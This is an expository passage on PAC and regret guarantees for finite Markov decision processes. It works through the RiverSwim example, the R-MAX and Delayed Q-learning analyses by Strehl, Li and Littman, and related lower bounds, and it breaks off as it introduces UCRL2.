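# PAC and regret guarantees for finite Markov decision processes, and what they leave unsaid when the environment changes

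## What do PAC and regret guarantees for a Markov decision process promise?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, enters a new situation and acts again. The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). A finite, or tabular, MDP has finitely many situations and actions.

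Since the 1990s, researchers have proved limits on how much experience an agent needs, or how much reward it must give up, before it behaves almost as well as someone who knew the environment from the start. PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees limit the number of mistakes or the amount of practice, with a stated probability. Regret guarantees limit the total reward lost. The landmark results are from Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, on the number of mistakes; Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), on regret in a task that never restarts; and Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), on regret in tasks that restart. All three apply to an unknown environment that stays the same while the agent learns.

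### A river with six states

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) uses a small test problem called RiverSwim, which is still a common benchmark. Six states form a chain, and a swimmer starts near the left end. At every step the swimmer chooses to swim left, with the current, or right, against it. Swimming left always works, and at the left end it gives a reward of 5. Swimming right usually leaves the swimmer in the same place, sometimes moves it one state forward, and occasionally moves it back. The reward at the right end is 10,000.

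The exact probabilities vary from paper to paper. In this example, a stroke to the right succeeds with probability 0.35, leaves the swimmer in place with probability 0.60 and lets it slip back with probability 0.05. The swimmer cannot slip back from the first state, so there the stroke succeeds with probability 0.40 and otherwise leaves it in place. Most theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, so we divide the rewards by 10,000. A left stroke in the first state then earns a reward of 0.0005, and a right stroke in the last state earns 1.

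This is a small but complete MDP with S = 6 states, A = 2 actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and rewards r(s,a). It is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a swimmer in state 3 faces the same chances however it got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V^π(s) is the total reward that the policy π earns on average from state s. Write V∗ for the best achievable value, and Q∗(s,a) for the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. If the task ends after H steps, the Bellman equation links the value at step h to the value one step later:

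Qₕ∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁∗(s′), summed over next states s′, and Vₕ∗(s) = the largest Qₕ∗(s,a) over actions a.

We can solve the equation backwards from the last step, because no reward can be earned after it. With one step left, the last state is worth 1. With two steps left, the fifth state is worth 0.35, the chance of reaching the last state in time. With three left, the fourth state is worth 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.12. Each additional step lets the large reward affect the value of one more state back along the chain. With six steps left, swimming right from the first state is worth about 0.0080 and swimming left 0.0030. With only five left, a swimmer in the first state can't reach the last state in time to collect the large reward, so left becomes the better choice. In a task with a deadline, the best action can therefore depend on the time remaining as well as on the state.

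Anyone who knows P and r can do this arithmetic, which is called planning. A learner typically knows S, A and the length of the task, and often the rewards, but has to discover P. The difficulty depends on how it can sample transitions. In the usual setting, which this example was designed for, the learner sees only the transitions it experiences, so it must reach the sixth state before it can learn what happens there. Other theorems assume a simulator, also called a generative model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines this as access to sample transitions from any state and action the learner chooses. In the river example, the learner could request a thousand samples from each of the 12 state–action pairs. With a simulator, the learner still has to estimate P but doesn't have to explore, so a bound proved with a simulator does not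 automatically apply to a learner without one.

### Episodic, discounted and average reward

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ways to add up reward over time.

In the **episodic** setting the task restarts every H steps. The value from step h is

Vₕ^π(s) = E[rₕ + rₕ₊₁ + … + r_H | sₕ = s],

where E denotes an average over chance. It lies between 0 and H. After K episodes the learner has taken T = KH steps. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode, as in the river, the task is time-homogeneous; if they may differ from step to step, it is time-inhomogeneous.

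In the **discounted** setting the task runs forever, and each reward counts for less the later it arrives, by a factor γ < 1 per step:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s].

This value is at most 1/(1−γ), which plays the role of H. The choice of γ can change which policy is best. With γ = 0.95, always swimming right from the first state is worth at least 0.47, and always swimming left is worth 0.01. With γ = 0.3, swimming right is worth less than 0.0001 and swimming left about 0.0007, because the large reward is too many steps away to add much value.

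In the **average-reward** setting the task also runs forever, but what counts is the reward per step in the long run:

ρ^π = the limit of E[r₁ + … + r_T] / T as T grows.

A detour of a million steps doesn't lower the long-run average reward, provided that it ends. Regret bounds for this setting therefore need some measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer used the diameter D. Each ordered pair of states has a shortest average travel time, achieved by the policy that is fastest for that trip, and D is the largest of these times. In the river example, the longest trip is from the first state to the last, and D is about 16 steps. If some state is unreachable from another, D is infinite and a bound containing it guarantees nothing.

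### What each guarantee counts

**Sample complexity of exploration** is a count of mistakes, which Kakade defined in 2003 and Strehl and colleagues adopted. Let πₜ be everything the learner would do from step t onwards, including its future exploration. The sample complexity is

the number of steps t at which V^πₜ(sₜ) < V∗(sₜ) − ε.

An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, this number stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ), with probability at least 1−δ. The user chooses ε, the shortfall they will tolerate, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and gives both to the learner before it starts.

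The definition is lenient. Mistakes can happen at any time and be as bad as the range of the rewards allows. Strehl and Littman explain that the timing can't be restricted because a learner may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment, and will have to make its mistakes there once it arrives. The definition also doesn't require the learner to detect when it has become good. The comparison always starts from the current state sₜ. If an early error strands the learner in a poor region, V∗(sₜ) is low there too, so the learner counts as near-optimal as soon as it does nearly as well as is possible from there.

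**A policy-output PAC guarantee** is closer to the original PAC idea, which Valiant introduced for classification in 1984. The learner practises for a set number of episodes N(ε,δ) and then returns a policy π̂. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the condition in this form: with probability at least 1−δ,

V₁∗(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁) ≤ ε,

where s₁ is the starting state, or an average over starting states. Again the user picks ε and δ. Reward lost during practice does not count at all, which suits a learner that trains in a laboratory and worries a hospital.

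The number of episodes needed depends much more strongly on the accuracy ε than on the confidence 1−δ. The best possible number grows like SAH³·log(1/δ)/ε², so making δ a thousand times smaller, from 0.05 to 0.00005, multiplies it by about 3.3, while halving ε multiplies it by four. The right choice of ε also depends on the task. In a six-step episode that starts in the first state of the river, the best policy earns about 0.0080, so a guarantee with ε = 0.01 is worthless because every policy satisfies it. Only an ε below about 0.005 rules out a swimmer who always goes left, and at ε = 0.004, SAH³/ε² is 162 million episodes. This figure is based on the worst-case rate for MDPs of this size, without constants and logarithms, so it does not predict how many episodes this river would need.

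**Regret** is the total amount lost. In the episodic setting, with πₖ the policy that the learner follows in episode k,

Regret(K) = Σ (V₁∗(s₁) − V₁^πₖ(s₁)), summed over episodes k = 1, …, K.

In the average-reward setting, regret after T steps is Tρ∗ − (r₁ + … + r_T), where ρ∗ is the best achievable reward per step. Regret has no ε, so it sets no threshold at which the learner is good enough. A δ appears only if the bound holds with probability 1−δ, so a bound on expected regret has neither ε nor δ. The bound typically grows like √K, where K is the number of episodes. Running four times as many episodes therefore doubles the bound on total loss and halves the bound on loss per episode, which shrinks towards zero.

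Suppose that one learner loses 0.5 in each of 10 episodes and nothing in 990 others, while another loses 0.005 in each of 1,000 episodes. Both have a regret of 5. The first learner has 10 episodes with a loss above 0.01, and the second has none. If the threshold is 0.001, the counts are 10 and 1,000. Theorems are therefore needed to establish whether a bound on one of these measures implies a bound on another.

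### Random exploration and optimism

The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time, but on a chain this can take impractically long. With the chances given above, a swimmer who always goes right reaches the last state after about 16 steps on average. One who tosses a fair coin at every step needs about 940, because that swimmer moves back three times as often as forward. Each additional state roughly triples the coin-tosser's time. In a river of 20 states, the coin-tosser needs about 4.6 billion steps, while the swimmer who always goes right needs about 62.

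Most practical learners are ε-greedy: they usually take the action that looks best so far, but with a small probability (also written ε, but unrelated to the accuracy above) they pick one at random. In the river, this works worse than acting purely at random, because a learner that has found the small reward on the left will keep going left. With an exploration rate of 10%, it needs about 460 million steps to reach the last state of the six-state river even once. Strehl and Littman report that a simple ε-greedy learner fails to learn the task quickly.

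A simple theoretical example is the "combination lock", a chain on which a single wrong action rules out any reward for that episode. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that with two actions and H steps, random play finds the rewarding sequence with probability 2^−H, so a learner that explores this way needs on the order of 2^H episodes before its regret bound becomes meaningful. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the construction back to Koenig and Simmons and uses it to show a weakness of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates of Q∗ after every step. If all the estimates start at zero, every reward is zero and no estimate changes until the learner happens on the right sequence.

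Nearly all the algorithms with good guarantees avoid this trap through optimism. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) describes the principle. The learner assigns each state and action the highest value that is still plausible given the data, then follows the policy that is best under those values. In practice, the learner adds a bonus to the estimated value. A simple bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state and β is a constant, so the bonus shrinks as n grows.

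In the river example, an optimistic learner assumes that the unvisited states upstream have high rewards, so it swims there. It then either collects those rewards or gathers the data that will correct its error. A wrong belief about a state can reduce the learner's reward only while the learner keeps visiting that state, and each visit helps correct the belief. The main proofs make this argument precise by counting visits.

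Osband and colleagues studied posterior sampling, an effective alternative to optimism. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one MDP at random, in proportion to how plausible it considers each, and acts optimally for that MDP. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves that this method achieves the best possible rate in Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over MDPs drawn from the learner's prior. This guarantee is weaker than a bound that holds for each individual MDP.

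### Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities

"As the data still plausibly allow" needs a number, and two inequalities supply it. Take n independent measurements of a quantity that lies between 0 and b. Hoeffding's inequality limits the distance between their average and the true mean: with probability at least 1−δ,

|average − mean| ≤ b·√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

If the learner has tried to swim right from state 3 a thousand times, then b = 1 and, with δ = 0.05, its estimate of the chance of success is within 0.043 of the true value. Halving that margin takes four times as many attempts.

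Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance σ² of the measurements. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, with probability at least 1−δ,

|average − mean| ≤ √(2σ²·ln(4/δ) / n) + 2b·ln(4/δ) / (3n).

Bernstein's inequality is much tighter than Hoeffding's when measurements vary little relative to their possible range. For example, if the values of possible next states lie between 0 and 20 but the next state's value has a standard deviation of only 1, then after a thousand samples, again with δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of 0.86 and Bernstein's gives 0.15. Bernstein's bound is sometimes looser. For the success chance of 0.35 above, it is 0.048, compared with Hoeffding's 0.043. A learner does not know the variance σ², but another version of Bernstein's inequality uses the sample variance instead, with slightly larger constants.

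Both inequalities assume independent measurements, but a learner's measurements are not quite independent, because what it sees affects where it goes next. Strehl and Littman show that the chance of a learner observing any particular sequence of outcomes from one state and action is at most the chance that independent draws would produce it. An upper limit on the probability of a misleading sample therefore applies to the learner's experience too.

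### How to read the bounds

A learner needs such an estimate for every state and action at once. The usual remedy is to divide δ among them. For the river's 12 state-action pairs, this replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(24/δ) and raises the error from 0.043 to 0.056. Theorists tend to leave out this increase because it is only logarithmic in the number of pairs. O(·) ignores constant factors, and Õ(·) ignores logarithmic factors too.

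The Õ notation can hide large logarithmic factors. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) works out these factors for a list of bounds that are all written as Õ(√(H³SAK)). The extra factor is log K for UCBVI, the algorithm of Azar, Osband and Munos, and (log K)³ for another algorithm, Euler. At a million episodes, these factors are about 14 and 2,600.

Minimax analysis measures an algorithm's loss on the MDP of a given size that is hardest for it. A lower bound, written Ω(·), means that every algorithm incurs at least this loss on some MDP of that size. An algorithm is minimax optimal if its guarantee matches the lower bound, in common usage up to logarithmic factors. Such an algorithm can still be slow on an easy MDP.

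A last trap lies in the notation. Papers variously write regret bounds in terms of steps T or episodes K. Since T = KH,

√(HSAT) = √(H²SAK).

This is the minimax rate for time-homogeneous tasks. For time-inhomogeneous tasks the rate is √(H³SAK), and *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues et al., 2020) proves lower bounds for that case. The rate is higher because, if the river's current may change from step to step, the learner has H rivers to learn instead of one. Counting "state 3 at step 7" as a separate state turns S states into HS, which adds a factor of H under the root. For the river with H = 20 and K = 10,000, the homogeneous rate is about 6,900 and the inhomogeneous rate about 31,000, while the largest possible loss is HK = 200,000. A reader who compares a bound in T with a bound in K, or a homogeneous bound with an inhomogeneous one, can easily mistake the difference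 for an improvement.

The table lists the main results in the same notation. R-MAX, Delayed Q-learning, UCRL2, UCBVI and MORE-UCBVI are algorithms, and "large K" means the bound takes this form only after enough episodes.

| Year | Result | Setting | Promise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | R-MAX, analysed by Strehl and colleagues | discounted | PAC-MDP | Õ(S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶)) mistakes |
| 2009 | Delayed Q-learning, analysed by Strehl and colleagues | discounted | PAC-MDP | Õ(SA / (ε⁴(1−γ)⁸)) mistakes |
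| 2010 | UCRL2, by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer | average-reward | regret | Õ(DS√(AT)) |
| 2017 | UCBVI, by Azar, Osband and Munos | episodic, time-homogeneous | regret | Õ(√(HSAT)) = Õ(√(H²SAK)), large K |
| 2020 | Lower bound, by Domingues and colleagues | episodic, time-inhomogeneous | regret | Ω(√(H³SAK)) |
| 2025 | Optimal rate, as surveyed by Steier | episodic, time-inhomogeneous | policy-output PAC | SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithms |
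| 2026 | Posterior sampling, analysed by Goo and Hong | episodic, time-inhomogeneous | Bayesian regret | Õ(√(H³SAK)), large K |
| 2026 | MORE-UCBVI, by Zamir and colleagues | episodic, time-inhomogeneous | expected regret | O(√(H³SAK)), large K |

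## How did Strehl, Li and Littman bound the number of mistakes a learner makes?

By 2009, several algorithms had polynomial bounds on their number of mistakes, each proved separately. Strehl, Li and Littman unified these proofs in one theorem with three conditions and applied it to two very different learners, R-MAX and Delayed Q-learning. They worked in the discounted setting, where no value can exceed 1/(1−γ).

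### E3, R-MAX and MBIE

A learner has to decide when it has seen enough of part of the environment to trust its estimates. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) handled this with the E3 ("Explicit Explore or Exploit") algorithm. In an unfamiliar state, E3 takes the action it has tried least often there. Once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it counts the state as known. When it reaches a known state, it makes two plans using a model of only the known states. One collects as much reward as possible without leaving those states, and the other leaves them as fast as possible. If the first plan is worth almost as much as the optimal policy, E3 returns it and stops. Otherwise, E3 follows the second plan to gather data in unfamiliar states.

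Kearns and Singh proved, in their "explore or exploit" lemma, that at least one of these plans always works. Suppose that over the next T steps the best policy earns α more than any policy can earn inside the known states. The extra reward must come from outside them, so if no run of T steps can earn more than G in total, the best policy must leave the known states with probability at least α/G. The escape plan is at least as likely to leave. E3 needs a lot of data because the number of tries that makes a state known grows with the fourth power of S/ε.

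The learner in Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-MAX* (2002) needs only one plan. It starts with a model in which every action in every state earns the largest possible reward, and corrects the model as data come in. The best plan in such a model either collects real reward or leads the learner to something unfamiliar. Kakade's 2003 thesis, which introduced the count of mistakes, sharpened the analysis. According to *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a chronology of the field, the thesis gave a bound of order S²A and removed an assumption about how quickly policies settle into their long-run behaviour.

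Strehl and Littman analysed model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which puts a confidence interval around every estimated reward and transition distribution, then follows the best policy for the most favourable MDP inside those intervals. It has no sharp line between known and unknown state-action pairs. A simpler variant, MBIE-EB, adds the bonus β/√n to each value. For both algorithms, Strehl and Littman proved the same bound that Kakade had proved for R-MAX, up to logarithmic factors. (Kakade's version has a lower power of 1/(1−γ), but only because he scaled values to lie between 0 and 1.) MBIE is provably better than R-MAX on some tasks. If the environment has a single state and many actions, R-MAX tries each action equally often before it chooses, while MBIE drops an action as soon as the data show it to be inferior.

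### R-MAX on the river

The version of R-MAX that Strehl and colleagues analysed has one main setting, a number m. It treats a state–action pair as unknown until it has tried that pair m times.

1. Set Q(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) for every pair.
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest Q.
3. If the pair is still unknown, record the reward and the next state.
4. When a pair reaches m tries, declare it known, fix its estimated reward r̂ and transition probabilities P̂ for good, and recompute all the values. Then return to step 2.

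Step 4 solves these equations:

Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) for known pairs, and

Q(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) for unknown pairs.

In the six-state river with γ = 0.95, all 12 state-action pairs start with a value of 1/(1−γ) = 20. If the swimmer goes left whenever two actions tie, it begins with m left strokes in the first state, earning 0.0005 each time and staying there. The left stroke then becomes known, and its value drops to 0.0005 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.0005. The right stroke is still valued at 20, so the swimmer goes right next.

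About 40% of the right strokes reach state 2. Both actions there are unknown, so the tie-break sends the swimmer back to the left, and it shuttles between the two states until it has made m right strokes in state 1. If its estimate of the success rate is accurate, the recomputed values in state 1 are about 17.7 for right and 16.8 for left. Right remains better because state 2 still has a value of 20. After m left strokes in state 2, the swimmer tries right there, reaches state 3, and continues upstream in the same way. Over the whole run, it can make at most 12m strokes on unknown pairs.

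### Delayed Q-learning

In 2006, Strehl, Li and Littman, with Eric Wiewiora and John Langford, introduced Delayed Q-learning, the first model-free algorithm with a PAC-MDP guarantee. "Model-free" here means that the algorithm stores only a value and a few counters for each state-action pair, so its memory grows with SA, while a full table of transition probabilities would need S²A entries.

Like R-MAX, it starts from optimistic values and always takes the action with the highest Q. After m tries of a pair, it attempts this update:

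Q_new(s,a) = (1/m) Σ (rᵢ + γVᵢ(sᵢ)) + ε₁, summed over the last m tries.

Here rᵢ is the reward and sᵢ the next state on the i-th of those tries, and Vᵢ(sᵢ) is the highest Q in sᵢ at the time. The small constant ε₁ keeps the result optimistic. The learner makes the change only if it lowers Q(s,a) by at least ε₁. Either way, it discards the m samples. If an attempt fails and no value has changed since the learner began collecting those samples, it stops collecting for that pair until some value changes.

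Each successful update lowers a state-action pair's value by at least ε₁, and no value can fall below zero, so a pair can have at most 1/(ε₁(1−γ)) successful updates.

On the river, the first m left strokes under Delayed Q-learning lower the value of "left" to about 19, as in R-MAX. The next m right strokes lower "right" only from 20 to 19, because the swimmer still values both possible next states at 20 during those strokes. Another m right strokes bring it to about 18.4. R-MAX reaches 17.7 after its first m right strokes because it keeps its estimates and solves for all the values together. Delayed Q-learning moves information back one step per update and needs fresh data each time.

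### The general theorem

The theorem applies to any learner that keeps a value Q(s,a) for each state-action pair and takes the action with the highest value in its current state. At each step t, the proof requires a set K of "known" pairs, which may depend only on what has happened so far. For R-MAX, K contains the pairs the learner has tried at least m times.

Strehl and colleagues use K to define the known state-action MDP, written M_K. In M_K, pairs in K keep their true rewards and transition probabilities. Any other pair (s,a) leads to a state that the agent can never leave, where it earns (1−γ)Q(s,a) on every step, so the pair's value equals the learner's own estimate, Q(s,a). M_K is used only in the proof, because the learner doesn't know the true probabilities.

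An escape is a step on which the learner tries a pair outside K. As long as the learner neither escapes nor changes a value, it behaves in the real environment exactly as it would in M_K. K can change only when one of these events occurs.

Write Vₜ(s) for the highest Q in state s at step t, and πₜ for the policy that picks those actions. The theorem has three conditions, which must all hold throughout the run with probability at least 1−δ:

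- Optimism: Vₜ(s) ≥ V∗(s) − ε. The learner never underestimates a state by more than ε.
- Accuracy: Vₜ(s) − V^πₜ(s) ≤ ε, with V^πₜ measured in M_K. The learner's values are close to what its policy would earn there.
- Bounded learning: value updates and escapes together number at most ζ.

If they hold, then with probability at least 1−2δ the learner is within 4ε of optimal on all but

O( ζ · V_max / (ε(1−γ)) · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) )

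steps, where V_max is an upper limit on the values. Using ε/4 in place of ε turns 4ε into ε and changes only the constants.

The proof begins by dropping rewards more than H = (1/(1−γ))·ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) steps away, because discounting makes them worth at most ε in total. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, H is about 106 steps.

Now fix a step t, and let p be the probability that the learner updates a value or escapes at least once in the next H steps. Without such an event, it earns just what πₜ would earn in M_K. With one, it loses at most 2V_max by comparison. Its value over those H steps is therefore at least

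V^πₜ(sₜ) in M_K over H steps − 2V_max·p
≥ V^πₜ(sₜ) in M_K − ε − 2V_max·p (the cut-off lowers the value by at most ε)
≥ Vₜ(sₜ) − 2ε − 2V_max·p (accuracy)
≥ V∗(sₜ) − 3ε − 2V_max·p (optimism).

If p is below ε/(2V_max), the last term is less than ε, so the learner is within 4ε of optimal and step t is not a mistake. In the example, this threshold is 0.1/40, or 1 in 400, so a mistake is possible only when the learner has at least a 1-in-400 chance of an update or an escape within the next 106 steps.

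The number of such steps is limited because at most ζ updates or escapes can occur in the whole run. Each step is like tossing a coin that lands heads, meaning an update or an escape occurs, with probability at least ε/(2V_max). With high probability, such a coin lands heads more than ζ times after about ζ·V_max/ε tosses, up to a factor of ln(1/δ). Each toss takes up to H steps to resolve, so the learner can make at most on the order of ζ·H·V_max/ε·ln(1/δ) mistakes, which is the theorem's bound.

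This is the explore or exploit lemma without an explicit decision about whether to explore. E3 has to make that decision, whereas an optimistic learner always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The proof shows that the learner then either behaves near-optimally or has a fair chance of learning something.

### From the theorem to the two bounds

For R-MAX, the remaining task is to choose m. Each known pair has up to S transition probabilities. With m samples, the total error of the estimated distribution, summed over next states, is about √(S/m). An error of size x in the probabilities can change a policy's value by about x/(1−γ)², because it misdirects the learner on each of roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and each misdirection costs up to 1/(1−γ). Keeping the change below ε means that

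√(S/m) ≲ ε(1−γ)², so m is of order S / (ε²(1−γ)⁴).

This gives accuracy. Optimism follows because M_K replaces the unknown pairs with the highest value possible, which can only raise the value of a state. Escapes number at most SA·m, since a pair leaves the unknown set after m tries. With V_max = 1/(1−γ), the theorem multiplies this by 1/(ε(1−γ)²), up to logarithms:

SA · S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) · 1/(ε(1−γ)²) = S²A / (ε³(1−γ)⁶).

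One factor of S comes from the number of states, and the other from estimating a distribution over S possible next states. Strehl and colleagues note that the second factor disappears if every action has only a few possible next states. In the river, each action has at most three.

Delayed Q-learning averages samples of a single number between 0 and about 1/(1−γ) instead of estimating a distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an m of order 1/(ε₁²(1−γ)²), which depends on S only logarithmically. Its set K is also different and contains the state-action pairs whose values are at most 3ε₁ above what the Bellman equation would give using the learner's own values for the next states. These errors can add up to 3ε₁/(1−γ) over the horizon, so the proof sets ε₁ = ε(1−γ)/3.

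Induction shows that the learner's value estimates stay optimistic, meaning they are at least Q∗. If every estimate is still at least Q∗, then with high probability an average of m samples falls below Q∗ by at most ε₁, and the update adds ε₁ back. A state-action pair outside K gets a successful update within 2m further tries, so the learner escapes from K at most 2m times for each successful update.

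| Up to constants and logarithms | R-MAX | Delayed Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per estimate, m | S/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) | 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) |
| Updates and escapes, ζ | SA·m | SA·m/(ε(1−γ)²) |
| Mistakes | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) |

Delayed Q-learning needs fewer samples for each estimate by a factor of S, but it may have to make new estimates up to 1/(ε(1−γ)²) times. Its bound is therefore smaller only when S exceeds 1/(ε(1−γ)²), which favors it in environments with very many states and a short horizon. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, that means more than 4,000 states, so R-MAX has a much better bound on the river, although even there m is about 96 million. A bound linear in S was a surprise in 2006 because it showed that a learner can act well with too few samples to estimate all the transition probabilities accurately.

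Prior knowledge helps the two algorithms differently. Strehl and colleagues allow any starting values U(s,a) that do not underestimate Q∗. The bound for R-MAX depends on how many pairs start with U(s,a) ≥ V∗(s) − ε, since the learner will not choose the others. The bound for Delayed Q-learning depends on the total amount by which U exceeds V∗. If every starting value is only ε too high, Delayed Q-learning has almost nothing to correct, but R-MAX must still try each pair that meets its threshold m times.

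### How many mistakes are unavoidable?

Strehl and colleagues also proved that some MDP forces at least

Ω( (SA/ε²) · ln(S/δ) )

mistakes. Their hard environment is a collection of S − 2 slot machines, and after every play the learner moves to one of them at random. On each machine, one action always pays 0.5 + ε. The other actions pay 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, except that one of them may have a winning probability of 0.5 + 2ε. To find out, the learner must distinguish a fair coin from a slightly biased one, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tries for each action on each machine. What it learns at one machine is no help at another. The S inside the logarithm arises because the learner has to avoid being unlucky on all the machines at once.

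The lower bound matches Delayed Q-learning's dependence on S, up to logarithms, but is much weaker than the upper bounds in its dependence on 1/(1−γ) and 1/ε. It has no factor of 1/(1−γ), and it contains 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁴ in the upper bounds. It also covers only learners that choose actions deterministically and change their policy only in the state they have just visited. R-MAX does not in general fit that description, because it replans for all states at once. Strehl and colleagues expected the result to hold without these restrictions.

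Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, proved a lower bound for every learner, with a cubic dependence on the horizon:

Ω( SA / (ε²(1−γ)³) · log(1/δ) ).

Strehl, Li and Littman added a waiting state to the slot machine. Every action has the same effect there, and the learner moves on after about 1/(1−γ) steps on average. It then has to pick one of A actions, and finding the best takes on the order of A/(ε²(1−γ)²) tries. The steps spent waiting before a bad choice also count as mistakes, because a mistake is defined by comparing V^π with V∗, and V^π already includes the choice the learner is going to make. Each bad choice therefore counts about 1/(1−γ) times, which raises the power of 1/(1−γ) in the bound from two to three.

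Lattimore and Hutter also found a learner that meets this bound up to logarithmic factors, assuming that each action has at most two possible next states and that the learner knows which states these are. Like MBIE, it plans in the most favourable MDP consistent with its data. It improves on R-MAX in two ways.

One of Lattimore and Hutter's ideas is to vary how many tries a pair needs before it counts as "known". R-MAX requires m tries of every pair, including those its current policy rarely reaches, so the proof has to allow for the many steps between visits to them. Lattimore and Hutter instead scale the required number of tries to how often the policy is likely to visit the pair. Errors in rarely visited pairs have little effect on the value, so fewer tries are enough, and this removes the extra factor of 1/ε from the bound.

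The other is Bernstein's inequality. They illustrate it with a two-state process in which only one state gives reward and the chance p of staying put exceeds γ. An error in p changes the value by about that error divided by (1−γ)², so under Hoeffding's inequality the learner needs 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) samples. But a process that nearly always stays put has a small variance, p(1−p), which is less than 1−γ. At p = 0.96 it is about 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. Bernstein's inequality takes this variance into account, which reduces the number of samples by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

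The same saving holds in general. The discounted sum of the step-by-step variances of the next state's value is only of order 1/(1−γ)², because together they make up the variance of a single total reward that never exceeds 1/(1−γ). The variance on any one step can itself be of order 1/(1−γ)², so bounding each step separately would give a sum of order 1/(1−γ)³.

The two-successor assumption is so restrictive that even the river violates it, since swimming right from a middle state can lead to three different states. Without the assumption, Lattimore and Hutter's 2012 argument gives a bound larger by a factor of S. In the published version, they replaced the assumption with a bound that grows with the number of non-zero transition probabilities, of which the river has fewer than 25 out of a possible 72. The upper and lower bounds therefore match when each action leads to only a few states,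 but differ when actions can lead to almost any state.

Later work narrowed that gap. He, Zhou and Gu (2020) list the main bounds in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*. One is for UCB-multistage-adv, a model-free learner that reaches the optimal rate with no restriction on next states, but only when ε is smaller than one over some polynomial in S, A and 1/(1−γ).

| Learner or result | Mistakes, up to logarithms | Condition |
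|---|---|---|
| R-MAX, in Strehl and colleagues | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) | none |
| Delayed Q-learning, in Strehl and colleagues | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸) | none |
| MoRmax, a 2010 refinement of R-MAX | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | none |
| Lattimore and Hutter, restricted case | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | at most two next states per action |
| Lattimore and Hutter, general case | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | none |
| UCB-multistage-adv | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | very small ε |
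| Lower bound, in Lattimore and Hutter | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | every learner |

The rate SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) also appears when the learner has a simulator. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) proved that this many samples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to estimate Q∗ to within ε. Their bound is on samples, so it is not interchangeable with the table's bounds on mistakes. Still, where the upper bounds are tight, having to explore does not change the powers of S, A, ε or 1−γ.

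### Regret in the discounted setting

He and colleagues add up the losses instead of counting mistakes:

Regret(T) = Σ (V∗(sₜ) − V^πₜ(sₜ)), summed over steps t = 1, …, T.

Here πₜ again stands for everything the learner would do from step t onwards. Each term is the shortfall that is compared with ε in the definition of the sample complexity of exploration.

Their algorithm, UCBVI-γ, adapts the episodic UCBVI to a task without restarts. It takes the action with the highest Q, updates its estimated transition probabilities P̂, and then updates each value once:

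Qₜ₊₁(s,a) = the smaller of Qₜ(s,a) and r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) · Vₜ(s′) + bonus.

The values start at 1/(1−γ) and can only fall. The bonus comes from Bernstein's inequality and uses the estimated variance of the next state's value. Unlike R-MAX, the algorithm has no threshold m and uses all its data. Its regret is at most

Õ( √(SAT) / (1−γ)^1.5 ),

and He and colleagues construct MDPs on which every learner has at least that much, up to logarithms. The upper bound takes this form once T exceeds about S³A²/(1−γ)⁴, provided that SA is at least of order 1/(1−γ). For smaller problems another term, of order √T/(1−γ)², is the larger one.

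Like the count of mistakes, and unlike episodic regret, this sum compares policies from the learner's current state, so a learner caught in a trap adds nothing to it. He and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs, and conclude that neither low regret nor few mistakes guarantees that the learner has found a good policy.

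## How did Jaksch, Ortner and Auer bound regret in a task that never restarts?

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure of regret that does count the cost of being stuck in a poor region. They compared the learner's total reward over T steps with Tρ∗, where ρ∗ is the best achievable reward per step. With probability at least 1−δ, their algorithm UCRL2 has a regret of at most

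34 · DS√(AT · log(T/δ))

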